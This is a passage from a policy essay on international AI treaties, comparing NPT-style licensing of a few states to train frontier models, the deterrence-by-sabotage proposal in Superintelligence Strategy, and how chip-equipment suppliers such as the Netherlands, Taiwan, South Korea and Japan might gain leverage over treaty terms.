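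Some proposals offer the leaders a privileged position to get them to agree. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge of the coalition but limits their training too. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a less equal arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Great powers would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and would cooperate to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other hostile groups. They would monitor one another largely through their own intelligence gathering, while chip buyers everywhere would face tighter tracking.

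A treaty could also copy the NPT more directly, by licensing a few states to train models above the threshold and forbidding everyone else to do so. Inspectors would have fewer large projects to watch, and the two governments whose participation matters most would have a reason to join. Smaller countries might gain protection from an uncontrolled race they could not stop, and perhaps guaranteed access to the resulting models.

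In return, they would give up the option of building such models themselves and depend on the licensed states for a technology that could affect their economies and armed forces. A promise of access would be worth little if the supplier could cut them off in a dispute. Basing status on who had already trained the largest models would also give every ambitious government a reason to train one before the deadline.

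Non-nuclear-weapon states lost leverage when they extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995. An AI treaty could avoid repeating that by having any special status expire after five years unless the other parties voted to renew it. It could also subject the licensed projects to stricter inspection than ordinary ones. The leading states would probably resist both terms, but doing so would make it harder for them to call the arrangement temporary.

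Smaller countries now make some of the equipment that the leaders in AI need, an advantage they lacked in the 1960s. The Netherlands could in principle refuse to service chip-making machines, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could make supplies conditional on inspection in every country that buys them, including the United States. But the three Asian suppliers depend on American protection, and the Dutch government has already restricted sales to China under American pressure. The four governments would have to act together before the treaty was signed to obtain terms that Washington did not want.
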